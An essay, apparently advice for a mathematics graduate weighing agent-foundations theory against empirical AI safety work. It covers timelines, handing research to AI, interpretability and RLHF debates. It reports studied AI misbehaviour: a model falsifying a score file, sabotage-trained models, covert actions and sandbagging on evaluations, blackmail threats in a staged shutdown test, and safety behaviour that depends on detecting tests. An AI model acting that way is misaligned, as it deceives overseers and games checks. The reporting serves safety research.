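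Forecasts can also shift by years within months, so a graduate shouldn't build a career on any one of them. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November both expected an automated researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

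Ord recommends planning with the whole probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks lasting disagreement among well-informed people should make everyone's range at least this broad. A critic replied that Ord could have narrowed his own range, at least to something like Lifland's.

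Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Work that has its effect in 2038, his median, keeps half. The graduate's work, which would have its effect in the early 2040s, keeps a little less than half. The forecast of Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, implies a roughly even chance that AI can do all white-collar work within months of the graduate starting a doctorate.

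### Planning for a later date

Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance that this will take until 2035. If she expects to achieve three times as much in the second case, the second case deserves slightly more of her attention, since 0.3 × 3 is 0.9 and 0.7 × 1 is 0.7. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, discusses this multiplier. It defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be right.

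People often argue that early dates have more leverage because fewer people are working on safety now and a rushed transition is riskier. Forethought accepts both points, but adds that later dates leave more time to train researchers, raise money and improve conceptual understanding. The value of the future also matters, and it enters the calculation in two ways:

- The impact of work against AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
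- The impact of other work on the future is the increase in that value multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover.

Two Forethought researchers estimated that a future without takeover would be 29% or 54% more valuable if full automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. By their figures, a person would have to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to do the same amount of good. They thought this plausible for experienced people who can start direct work at once. Direct work against takeover therefore has the most leverage if AI arrives towards the early end of a range from two to ten years, and other work on the future has the most leverage if AI takes longer than ten years. The researchers had little confidence in the figures and wrote that the ranking could easily have changed if they had made the estimates on a different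 day.

The case for focusing on 2027 is much weaker for a graduate who needs five years of training, because she isn't one of those experienced people. The type of theory matters too. Most agent foundations research aims to prevent takeover, but work on bargaining between AI systems may have its main effect later, if takeover is avoided. Forethought says a future without takeover could still go badly in several ways, including threats and failures to trade across different values. Someone who studies those problems has more reason to plan for the 2040s.

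AI that arrives later may also be of a different kind. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and he advises people who take late dates seriously to be less enthusiastic about methods tailored to the present. If the architecture changes, a general theory of agents should be more likely to remain useful than a technique for one kind of network. Dewey gave the theory some chance because advanced AI might not resemble the machine learning he knew, and later dates restore part of that chance.

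A pause would also lengthen the time available. Since August the AI Futures Project has said explicitly that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

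How much a slowdown helps a theorist depends on how long it lasts. Halving the pace of development would turn a one-year deadline into a two-year one, which is enough time to finish a set of experiments but not a fifteen-year research programme. The theorist needs something like the very long international halt that MIRI wants. Other safety researchers could spend that time experimenting on existing models, so it would favour theory over other work only if they stopped learning much from those experiments before the halt ended. A graduate who thinks a halt is the main hope should also consider helping to bring one about.

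Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that most people should still focus on early dates. He gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thinks people can target their work better when less will have changed by then, that early dates are riskier and so work on them can achieve more, and that thinking about the near future protects against some biases. He also expects work aimed at early dates to carry over to later ones better than the reverse.

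His point about skills carrying over is a strong one for a graduate. Someone who learns to run experiments on today's models can still move into theory in 2032 if progress slows, while a half-finished theory is of little use in 2028 unless AI can finish it.

### The handoff argument

Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, thinks that AI might do exactly that. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues roughly as follows:

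1. At some point AI will help with alignment research or do it alone.
2. People will have to choose what it works on. If they haven't described a line of research clearly enough to hand over, they must rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.
3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI along it and judge whether it deserves the effort.
4. Research done now improves that understanding, even if it remains hopelessly incomplete.
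5. So it can be worth making partial progress on problems that people alone would need decades to solve.

This argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely. Nesov thinks it applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because work on understanding or controlling language models may be useful soon anyway.

The problem of the agent offered $5 or $10 shows what a useful handoff might contain. Someone asking an AI for a theory of how an agent should reason about options it won't take could include the $5 and $10 example, the definitions theorists have tried, and the reason each one failed. The AI and its supervisors could then recognise a new proposal that repeats an old mistake. Writing this material takes much less time than solving the problem.

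#### Who would pay for the compute?

A commenter on Nesov's post objected that AI will pursue a line of research only if people direct it to or let it choose for itself. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect agent foundations, their automated researchers probably won't work on it. The commenter concluded that theorists should concentrate on credibility and on a path to impact that many people accept, because otherwise the work may achieve nothing.

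Another commenter thought this overstated the companies' importance. The commenter argued that no company has a large lead and that models close to the best are on sale, so theorists can direct the models themselves and should learn now how to use AI systems productively as researchers. The first side answered that companies control the compute and will keep more of it for their own projects once AI can automate research. The other side replied that at least five companies have plenty of compute, that theorists need only one of them to sell access, and that alignment research may not need vast amounts of compute.

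A third participant said access could end anyway, because a company might stop selling a model that could carry out cyberattacks, or one that could run profitable businesses for the company. If progress accelerates, a 90-day lag behind the best model could also mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today.

Later evidence partly supports the worry about access. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration in METR's report were internal and unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hasn't changed. Outside theorists may therefore have to work with weaker models than company researchers use. That would slow a handoff for them but not prevent it, since a theorist only needs a model that is good enough for the problem.

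#### Would the AI be trustworthy?

One commenter thought Nesov was assuming that a powerful AI would behave like a passive tool. The reply, in 2025, was that AI research assistants could behave this way because models at the time did. That reply is weaker now because autonomous agents were responsible for several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

Relying on AI for alignment research is partly circular, because people want the research in order to align AI but can't fully trust research from an AI they haven't aligned. They don't need to trust the AI where they can check its output. One commenter therefore suggested that, if AI assistance is coming soon, people should prioritize ways of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. In agent foundations, this would mean collecting the cases that any acceptable definition has to handle correctly, which would help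 more than adding another elaborate theory for an AI to extend.

Another critic rejected the whole plan, arguing that AI is becoming harder to correct as it grows more powerful, that safety research can't keep up with capabilities research, and that solving alignment wouldn't by itself prevent disaster. The critic thought governance was necessary, sufficient, and more tractable. This is an argument against nearly all technical safety work, including experiments on trained networks, so it isn't a reason for a graduate to prefer experiments to theory.

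#### Would the head start help?

If the current foundations are wrong, an AI that builds on them could entrench the mistake. The commenter who raised this danger suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. The danger is real because experts in the field still disagree about the blackmail case. Giving an AI Schwarz's criticisms alongside functional decision theory would be safer than giving it only an account written by the theory's defenders.

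An AI might also make the human contribution redundant. One commenter asked whether certain very ambitious projects would need so much superintelligence that people's initial progress would be negligible, and the same could be true of decision theory. If an AI can do in a month what would take theorists thirty years, it may need only a day to rediscover what they found in the first five. Another commenter compared theory with research on ageing, in which people collect data on processes that take decades, and AI can't easily recreate data that nobody collected. This comparison weakens the case for theory, because a sufficiently able reasoner could reconstruct most of its results by thinking. It could not so easily reconstruct people's considered judgment about which results answered the questions they cared about.

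The commenter who worried about entrenchment also guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term theory by a factor of ten. Working on decision theory takes time away from experiments and policy, and theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work will still matter. Another participant agreed with Nesov and added that people tend to treat their most likely scenario as certain.

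The factor of ten is one person's guess, and nobody in the discussion derived it, but some discount is clearly right. The handoff has to succeed at several stages, and each can fail even if the theory is good.

The length of the handoff also matters. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Forethought expects little time to use controlled AI labour if automation comes by 2027, and more if it comes later, because the later transition would probably be slower. Nesov's argument therefore doesn't require long timelines, but it is stronger if they are long.

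### Which parts of the research can AI do?

A theorist poses a problem, proposes definitions, proves what follows from them, checks the proofs, and judges whether the definitions capture what mattered about the problem. AI is improving faster at some of these tasks than at others.

AI is strongest at proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Lean removes most of the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. This is usually manageable for a familiar theorem about prime numbers, but in agent foundations the entire research problem is often to find the right formal statement.

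Developers can also help models prove more by using more compute on each question. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, describes a recent change in how far this extra compute helps. Early reasoning models probably stopped improving at about the longest reasoning they had practised in training, which might be 100,000 tokens (word-pieces) per task. Some newer ones keep improving far beyond that point, as did the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used 1,600 simulations per move in training but could benefit from many more in play.

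Tillman expects this to work best where a model can easily recognise that it has made progress, as in mathematics or hacking. A model searching for a proof can recognise when it has established a useful lemma, but one searching for the right definition of "agent" has no comparable signal, so a thousand times more compute may produce many more definitions without any way to choose among them. But Tillman expects the method to spread to new subjects as models learn to detect subtle differences in quality.

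Open-ended research is harder to automate. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from unpublished machine learning papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, which had clear tests, but the papers' original authors, who were best placed to judge the work as a whole, rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and developers have released better models since.

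METR found a similar division at Anthropic. Researchers there mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress.

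AI may soon automate judgment. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try. This is some evidence that AI can do more than carry out plans that people give it. But the tasks had verifiable answers, so the result doesn't show that a model could have judged whether functional decision theory was worth developing.

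Logical induction illustrates which parts of theoretical research these abilities would help with. Garrabrant and colleagues judged a reasoner by whether traders could exploit it. Once they had this criterion, they had to prove that a reasoner meeting it would have accurate beliefs about π and about its own beliefs. Models that can write hundreds of checkable manuscripts can probably help with such proofs. It is less clear that a model would have thought of the criterion or known that it was the one to pursue.

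Faster proof helps with definitions indirectly. A theorist could ask a model to derive the consequences of fifty rival definitions and discard those that lead to absurd results. This works only where people agree on what is absurd. Schwarz and the defenders of functional decision theory agree that it recommends refusing the blackmailer, but more theorems won't settle their disagreement about whether that is a fault.

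### Automation and empirical safety jobs

Experimental work on AI safety is at least as exposed to automation as theory. Much of it is writing code, running tests and analysing results, the tasks that developers have the most reason to make their models better at. The AI Futures Project expects an automated programmer before a fully automated researcher, so the routine part of an empirical researcher's job would be automated first. Once a company prefers automated researchers to the best human ones, it has little reason to keep human safety experimenters either, except to supervise or take responsibility.

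The years before that may still be good for experimenters. One commenter on Nesov's post expected a period when AI is very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it, and companies want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. The companies would probably hire people with recognised credentials and good relations with them. An experimenter who has worked with frontier systems fits that description better than an independent theorist does, and is more likely to have access to unreleased models. The same commenter suggested putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort. That is a reason for experimenters to spend more time now on choosing questions.

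New researchers in mathematics usually learn by proving modest results that a supervisor has already identified, and AI can take over this work more easily than any other part of the job. That leaves students fewer chances to develop good judgment, even though senior theorists who already have it may become far more productive. A graduate who chooses theory should therefore practise posing problems and criticising definitions from the start, and learn to check machine-written proofs, rather than expect to spend the first five years proving lemmas.

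## Working on scaling-adjacent problems instead

Scaling-adjacent work passes the assumptions test almost automatically, because it studies the trained network itself. It also does fairly well on prediction, since a researcher who expects a change to alter a model's behaviour can make the change and check. Its use is more doubtful, because developers sometimes adopt its results to make a better product, which helps pay for a more capable and more dangerous model. A graduate therefore has to ask what each result did for safety as well as whether anyone used it.

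### Four kinds of work

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing. People in scalable oversight look for ways to judge work that a person couldn't check alone, usually with help from other AI systems. Evaluators put models into test situations and measure how often they misbehave. Alignment training researchers change how models are trained and see whether their behaviour improves.

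| Work | An ordinary experiment | Mathematics | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Record a model's internal activity, alter part of it, see what changes in the output | Linear algebra, calculus | Minutes to days |
| Scalable oversight | Have two models argue opposite answers and see whether a weaker judge picks the right one | Game theory, complexity theory | Days with an AI judge, weeks with people |
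| Evaluation | Write a scenario containing a temptation, run it hundreds of times, read the transcripts | Statistics | Hours to days |
| Alignment training | Retrain a model, then test it on situations it hasn't seen | Optimisation, probability | Hours for a small model, weeks for a large one |

These times are rough and don't include the months it can take to build the tools. Most of the day goes to programming, debugging and reading model outputs. Someone who enjoys proofs but hates debugging will probably be unhappy in any of these jobs.

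The mathematics is mostly shallower than in agent foundations, but whether a result means anything often depends on it. Suppose an evaluator runs a scenario 300 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs are good evidence against rates above 1% but weak evidence against lower ones. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 3,000 clean runs.

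Scalable oversight has some deeper theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, studied an idealised debate between two AI systems in front of a judge. They showed that if both systems play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer given unlimited time. Real models don't play optimally and real judges make mistakes, so much of the work since has been experimental.

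### Reading what a model doesn't write down

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies reasoning that never appears in a model's output. It looks inside Anthropic's models for concepts that the model could talk about, whether or not it was about to.

A language model reads text as tokens, or word-pieces. At each position it keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer of the network updates. Multiplying the final list by a fixed matrix W gives a score for each token that could come next. An older technique applied W directly to the lists in the middle of the network, but it gave gibberish in the earlier layers, where the network encodes things differently. The new method first translates the middle list into the form that the last layer uses. For layer ℓ, the translation is the matrix

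J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

This is the average effect that a small change at position t would have on the final list at that position or any later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts. In a single prompt, the derivative would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with that prompt's particular use of it, and averaging removes most of the second effect. Their method, which they call the Jacobian lens, multiplies h by J_ℓ, rescales the result and then applies W to produce a ranked list of words.

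A word in this list could merely reflect a decision the network makes elsewhere. To test that, the researchers changed the network's activity without changing the prompt. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6. A single replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency, so all four calculations used the same representation.

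Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that deleting the most active of these patterns reduced the model's multi-step reasoning to near zero, though the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity.

Anthropic used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the readout. This passes the use test, though auditors can catch a model tampering with a file without the lens. The lens is more valuable when a model's output looks innocent. Anthropic tried it on a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, and found "secretly" and "fraud" in the readout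 even when the coding requests were ordinary and the output looked unremarkable.

The lens is approximate. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to one token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it might miss a goal that the model can't easily put into words. A worrying readout is therefore a reason to investigate, but a clean one is only weak evidence of safety. It is also unclear what would happen if developers trained models to produce clean readouts. Wentworth's warning about proxies applies because this training could move the reasoning somewhere the lens doesn't reach.

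The result also matters for theorists because trained networks apparently contain some stable structures that researchers can locate and edit, which is one of the things Ngo's version of agent foundations needs. Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, helped researchers find these structures. It holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many otherwise separate processes. Gurnee and colleagues used the theory to decide which properties to test for, but their method did not require a definition of an agent or a goal.

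### Training against scheming

Evaluators have found that frontier models sometimes act covertly, for instance by withholding information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for this behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert action and deception. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

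The thirtyfold reduction is large and carried over to new situations. But the training also made the models more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model detects no sign that it is being tested. Serious failures became rarer but still occurred.

The Jacobian lens gives researchers a way to study this problem. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. The lens's readout contains "fake" and "fictional" before the model has written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.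 Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried a new kind of training, in which they taught a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks, even though they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new concepts, such as "honest" and "integrity", largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the concepts caused it. This doesn't establish that the concepts would keep improving behaviour under heavy reinforcement learning that rewards something else.

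Boaz Barak is optimistic about the trend, but in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* he notes that models already know a lot about their own situation, so if they did become schemers, it would be hard to measure their alignment, let alone improve it. Experimenters get quick results, but the models they test can often tell they are in an experiment. Theorists haven't solved this problem yet either.

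### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Christiano had worked on agent foundations himself and co-wrote the paper on cooperation by proof. His *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016) considers the possibility that people would build advanced AI without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". He thought this likely enough to plan for. If it happened, people might have little time between realising it and having to align the result, so he thought they should start early. They could also start at once, because they could experiment on existing methods but not on ones nobody had thought of.

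MIRI's researchers objected that aligning such a system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano didn't think they had shown this. He argued that even if they were right, it would be valuable to find out why, because developers who knew they couldn't align a system would have a stronger reason to coordinate on not building it.

His prediction has held up well so far. The research strategy also depends on methods tested on today's models continuing to work on models that are better than their supervisors. Christiano never claimed that the simplest methods would. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still stands behind his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. The simplest plausible strategy, as he describes it, is to have people evaluate an AI's actions by their expected consequences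 and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected problems with this, since consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. But more ambitious methods would have to build on it, so somebody had to get the simple version working.

In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network learns to give each output a score r that predicts their choices. The usual model is

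P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so an output that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because the scores stop tracking people's judgment if the model optimises them too hard.

### Did the safety research mostly advance capabilities?

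In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo accuses alignment researchers of helping all three leading companies build more capable AI while continuing to describe this as safety work. His main example is RLHF. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. According to Ngo, their later engineering had little connection with those proposals, and someone who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same. That engineering led through a series of papers to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. ChatGPT, released later that year, used techniques from InstructGPT and took much of its code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some safety-minded researchers had joined the WebGPT project on the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

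Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved to DeepMind, started work on its first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that the raw networks were not that compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. In its first paper, Anthropic proposed training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. No such assistant existed yet, so the company was building one to align it.

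#### What the InstructGPT comparison shows

Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue, with no reinforcement learning. Ngo answered that hired raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The result is weaker evidence against Christiano than it looks. Ngo assumes that OpenAI had already trained the larger model on example answers, but the InstructGPT paper says that the two models differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data. The comparison is therefore between some such training and none. It shows that teaching a model to follow instructions was worth more to users than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much of that benefit came from reinforcement learning. The paper did find that RLHF improved on example answers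 alone at the same model size, but by a much smaller margin. A commenter also pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on the raters' own preferences, so the test probably favored it. Ngo conceded that allowing for this might greatly reduce the factor of 100. His remaining complaint is that Christiano's retrospective didn't discuss the result at all.

#### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano also thought that others would have developed RLHF without him. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used it or something equally good. This is plausible, but it reduces the credit as well as the blame, because Christiano's team didn't add much to safety by producing RLHF if it would have arrived at about the same time anyway. One commenter compared taking responsibility for only the good effects to accounting fraud.

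A further defence concerns overhangs, meaning unused potential that somebody could exploit suddenly. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have hidden how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Ngo replied that people used this argument to defend speeding up one input after another (algorithms, investment, public awareness) until hardly anything remained to slow progress later. A commenter defended a narrower claim that if systems reach a given level of ability earlier, when there are fewer chips, progress at that level is slower and people have more time to study nearly dangerous models. That may well be true, but nobody in the discussion quantified it. It also has to be weighed against ChatGPT's effect on investment, which one commenter in 2023 guessed had added around $10 billion to capabilities research.

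#### Rationalisation, or just an easier problem?

Ngo is confident that people who set out to advance alignment more than capabilities did roughly the opposite, and that their reasoning was too easily swayed by money, prestige and interesting work. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

A commenter on an earlier post by Ngo offered a simpler explanation, which was that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and that any effort to draw attention to powerful AI was bound to attract some people who wanted to build it. If so, the poor ratio doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no better route. Other commenters showed Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised a 2020 paper that used RLHF to train a model to write summaries. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had realised that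 the method would break if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, accepted that alignment work had accelerated investment but thought Ngo had assumed without argument that its benefits were near zero. Marks pointed out that models could be doing far more damage than they are, reasoning in a form that people can't read, or useless for any task that lacks a checkable answer. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck. Neither had a way to measure how much was luck, which is the main thing one would need to know to settle the dispute.

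For somebody choosing work now, what companies will do without their help matters more than the past. Another commenter argues that companies have their own reasons to solve problems that are easy to see, such as a chatbot that ignores instructions or cheats on a user's task, because those problems hurt sales. Solving them sooner may only bring the next model sooner. An extra researcher adds more on problems that customers won't notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The argument has limits, since a problem can be obvious enough for a company to spend money on but not obvious enough to make the whole industry wait for a solution. But it is a good reason to prefer auditing and evaluation to making assistants more helpful.

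### Would a successful theory do the same?

Commenters asked Ngo the same question about the research he now favours. One asked for an example of an insight from agent foundations that would help alignment but not capabilities, and whether the plan was otherwise to hope that nobody used the results to advance capabilities. Another argued that theory could be worse than engineering, because a scientific insight applies more widely than a trick for one kind of model. The commenter's example was the formal definition of universal intelligence by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. The definition grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI and helped to make general AI a clear target.

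Theory has done little to accelerate AI so far, since nobody applies results such as logical induction. But a precise account of how networks form plans would help people find unintended ones, and would very likely also help them train better planners. The risk therefore comes mostly from theory that succeeds. Theory is safer on average than improving today's models, mainly because it usually fails, whereas improvements to models feed into products almost at once.

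Theorists can keep dangerous results to themselves, as MIRI did with its engineering-heavy research, but secrecy has drawbacks, including that researchers get no credit for work they don't publish. Jan Kulveit describes an early 2023 retreat where his Prague group, which studies systems made up of many agents, discussed giving language models room to think before answering and building software around them to make them better at long tasks. Both ideas later became standard. The group published nothing about them, went back to theory, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next couple of years. Marks adds that keeping research secret holds back scientific progress.

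### Does the field pick easy problems?

John Wentworth made a different complaint in his postmortem *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, newcomers start with some hard part of the problem, discover after a few months how hard it is, and move to something they can make progress on. Those who move publish results, attract funding and train the next newcomers, so the field can drift towards easy problems without anybody intending it. He proposed recruiting people with about the technical depth of a physics postdoc and letting them form their own community.

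One theorist whom MIRI used to fund agreed with most of this but also blamed MIRI. It had promoted agent foundations, so when it declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were hopeless. The theorist also wanted the separate community to include experimenters, provided they designed experiments to test the theorists' proposals.

A commenter on Ngo's post gave an example that fits Wentworth's account. AI control is the study of how to get useful work from an AI safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Redwood Research took it up for reasons that depended on the strategic situation. The commenter thought many junior researchers then copied the topic without understanding those reasons, partly because their training programmes and short grants required them to produce code within days. The commenter would have preferred them to spend six weeks reading and then two weeks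 writing proposals that an AI company could carry out.

Marks gives the best reply, though he was answering Ngo. He thinks it is good scientific practice to study simple methods first. If researchers had gone straight to debate without testing RLHF, and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate itself had helped or only the human feedback that came with it. He also trusts results that other people can use more than results that seem deep, since researchers are bad at telling real progress from fashion. He says many people in interpretability consider their own field full of illusory progress.

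Wentworth's pattern applies to theorists too. Those who study programs that read each other's source code also choose a tractable problem, because proofs are available there. The two camps differ on whether easier problems lead to the hard one. Work on RLHF led to better RLHF, but according to Ngo, the more ambitious supervision methods it was meant to prepare for never properly arrived. Models' ability to recognise tests was at first a nuisance in evaluation and is now one of the central difficulties, which suggests that easy experiments can sometimes uncover hard problems. Ngo would accept some of this. He praises early interpretability research and other experiments meant to explain something surprising, and objects mainly to work that only tests whether a technique improves the next model.

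### Joining a frontier company

Much scaling-adjacent work happens inside the companies that build frontier systems, where staff can experiment on unreleased models, use far more compute than a university has, and build safety methods into the systems people use. The study of covert behaviour and the audit of Opus 4.6 both depended on a company's cooperation. Marks thinks many safety researchers should spend some time on production systems, partly so that they don't overlook dull improvements, such as making training tasks harder to cheat on.

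The first argument against joining an AI company's safety team is that these companies mostly produce more capable AI. The team's findings can go straight into the next product, and a contract may prevent the researcher from taking them elsewhere. A new employee who hopes to steer the company from inside has little influence over its strategy, which competition largely sets. One who hopes to sound the alarm in an emergency is less likely than senior staff to see the evidence, and can usually act only once, probably without a clear moment to do it. Training is a weaker reason to join than it sounds, because anyone good enough to get such a job could already do good research elsewhere.

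Marks, who works at Anthropic, accepts much of this. He thinks speeding up a preferred developer is very unlikely to be the best option for someone trying to improve the world. He also considers safety-minded employees a weak form of political leverage, which will get weaker as AI does more of the research. He says applied alignment work often just frees a colleague to do capabilities work, or the reverse. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results would also help competitors commercially. His list of better options includes METR, Redwood Research, Transluce, the British and American government institutes that test AI, and safety teams at the developers. He says whether people already on those teams should leave depends on the person.

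Marks compares his position to that of an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and added a scenario in which the improved weapons are so impressive that they attract hundreds of billions in new investment, and everyone who wanted to prevent the war ends up working on aim. This is too pessimistic about one researcher's choice, since one more person on a safety team won't set off an investment boom. The scenario is more worrying if a whole community makes the same choice, and Ngo thinks people should choose as if many others will do the same.

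Before accepting an offer, a graduate can ask what the team has published in the past year, who decides whether a result goes public, and whether the company would assign somebody else to the project if they declined. Marks warns that staff may present favourable evidence selectively or overstate how much the job will matter, and he advises discussing the decision with thoughtful people who don't work at an AI company.

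## Mathematics applied to trained networks

Someone who likes proofs but wants them to apply to existing AI can study learned systems mathematically. Four research programmes do this, each using a different branch of mathematics.

| Programme | Question | Mathematics | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Which of several solutions will training favour? | Algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics | 27 billion parameters |
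| Computational mechanics | What must a network keep track of to predict well? | Stochastic processes, linear algebra | Small transformers trained on artificial data |
| Heuristic arguments | How will a network behave on average, or in rare cases, if nobody runs it? | Probability, combinatorics | Under 1 million parameters, untrained |
| Debate theory | Can a weak judge get the truth out of stronger AIs? | Complexity theory, game theory | Commercial language models, under simpler rules than the latest theory proposes |

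No frontier developer has announced that it trains its models differently because of any of these programmes, so none has clearly passed the use test, though they do better on prediction.

### Singular learning theory

Training can find any of several solutions that do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, a network might learn to give correct answers or to give answers that raters like, and nobody would notice the difference until the raters made mistakes. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, describes which solution Bayesian learning makes most probable.

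The theory measures a solution's complexity by its learning coefficient, λ. Nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's form a region whose volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If a network has two parameters, and moving them by u and v from the solution adds u² + v² to the loss, the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the added loss is instead (u + v)², a change in one parameter can cancel a change in the other, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

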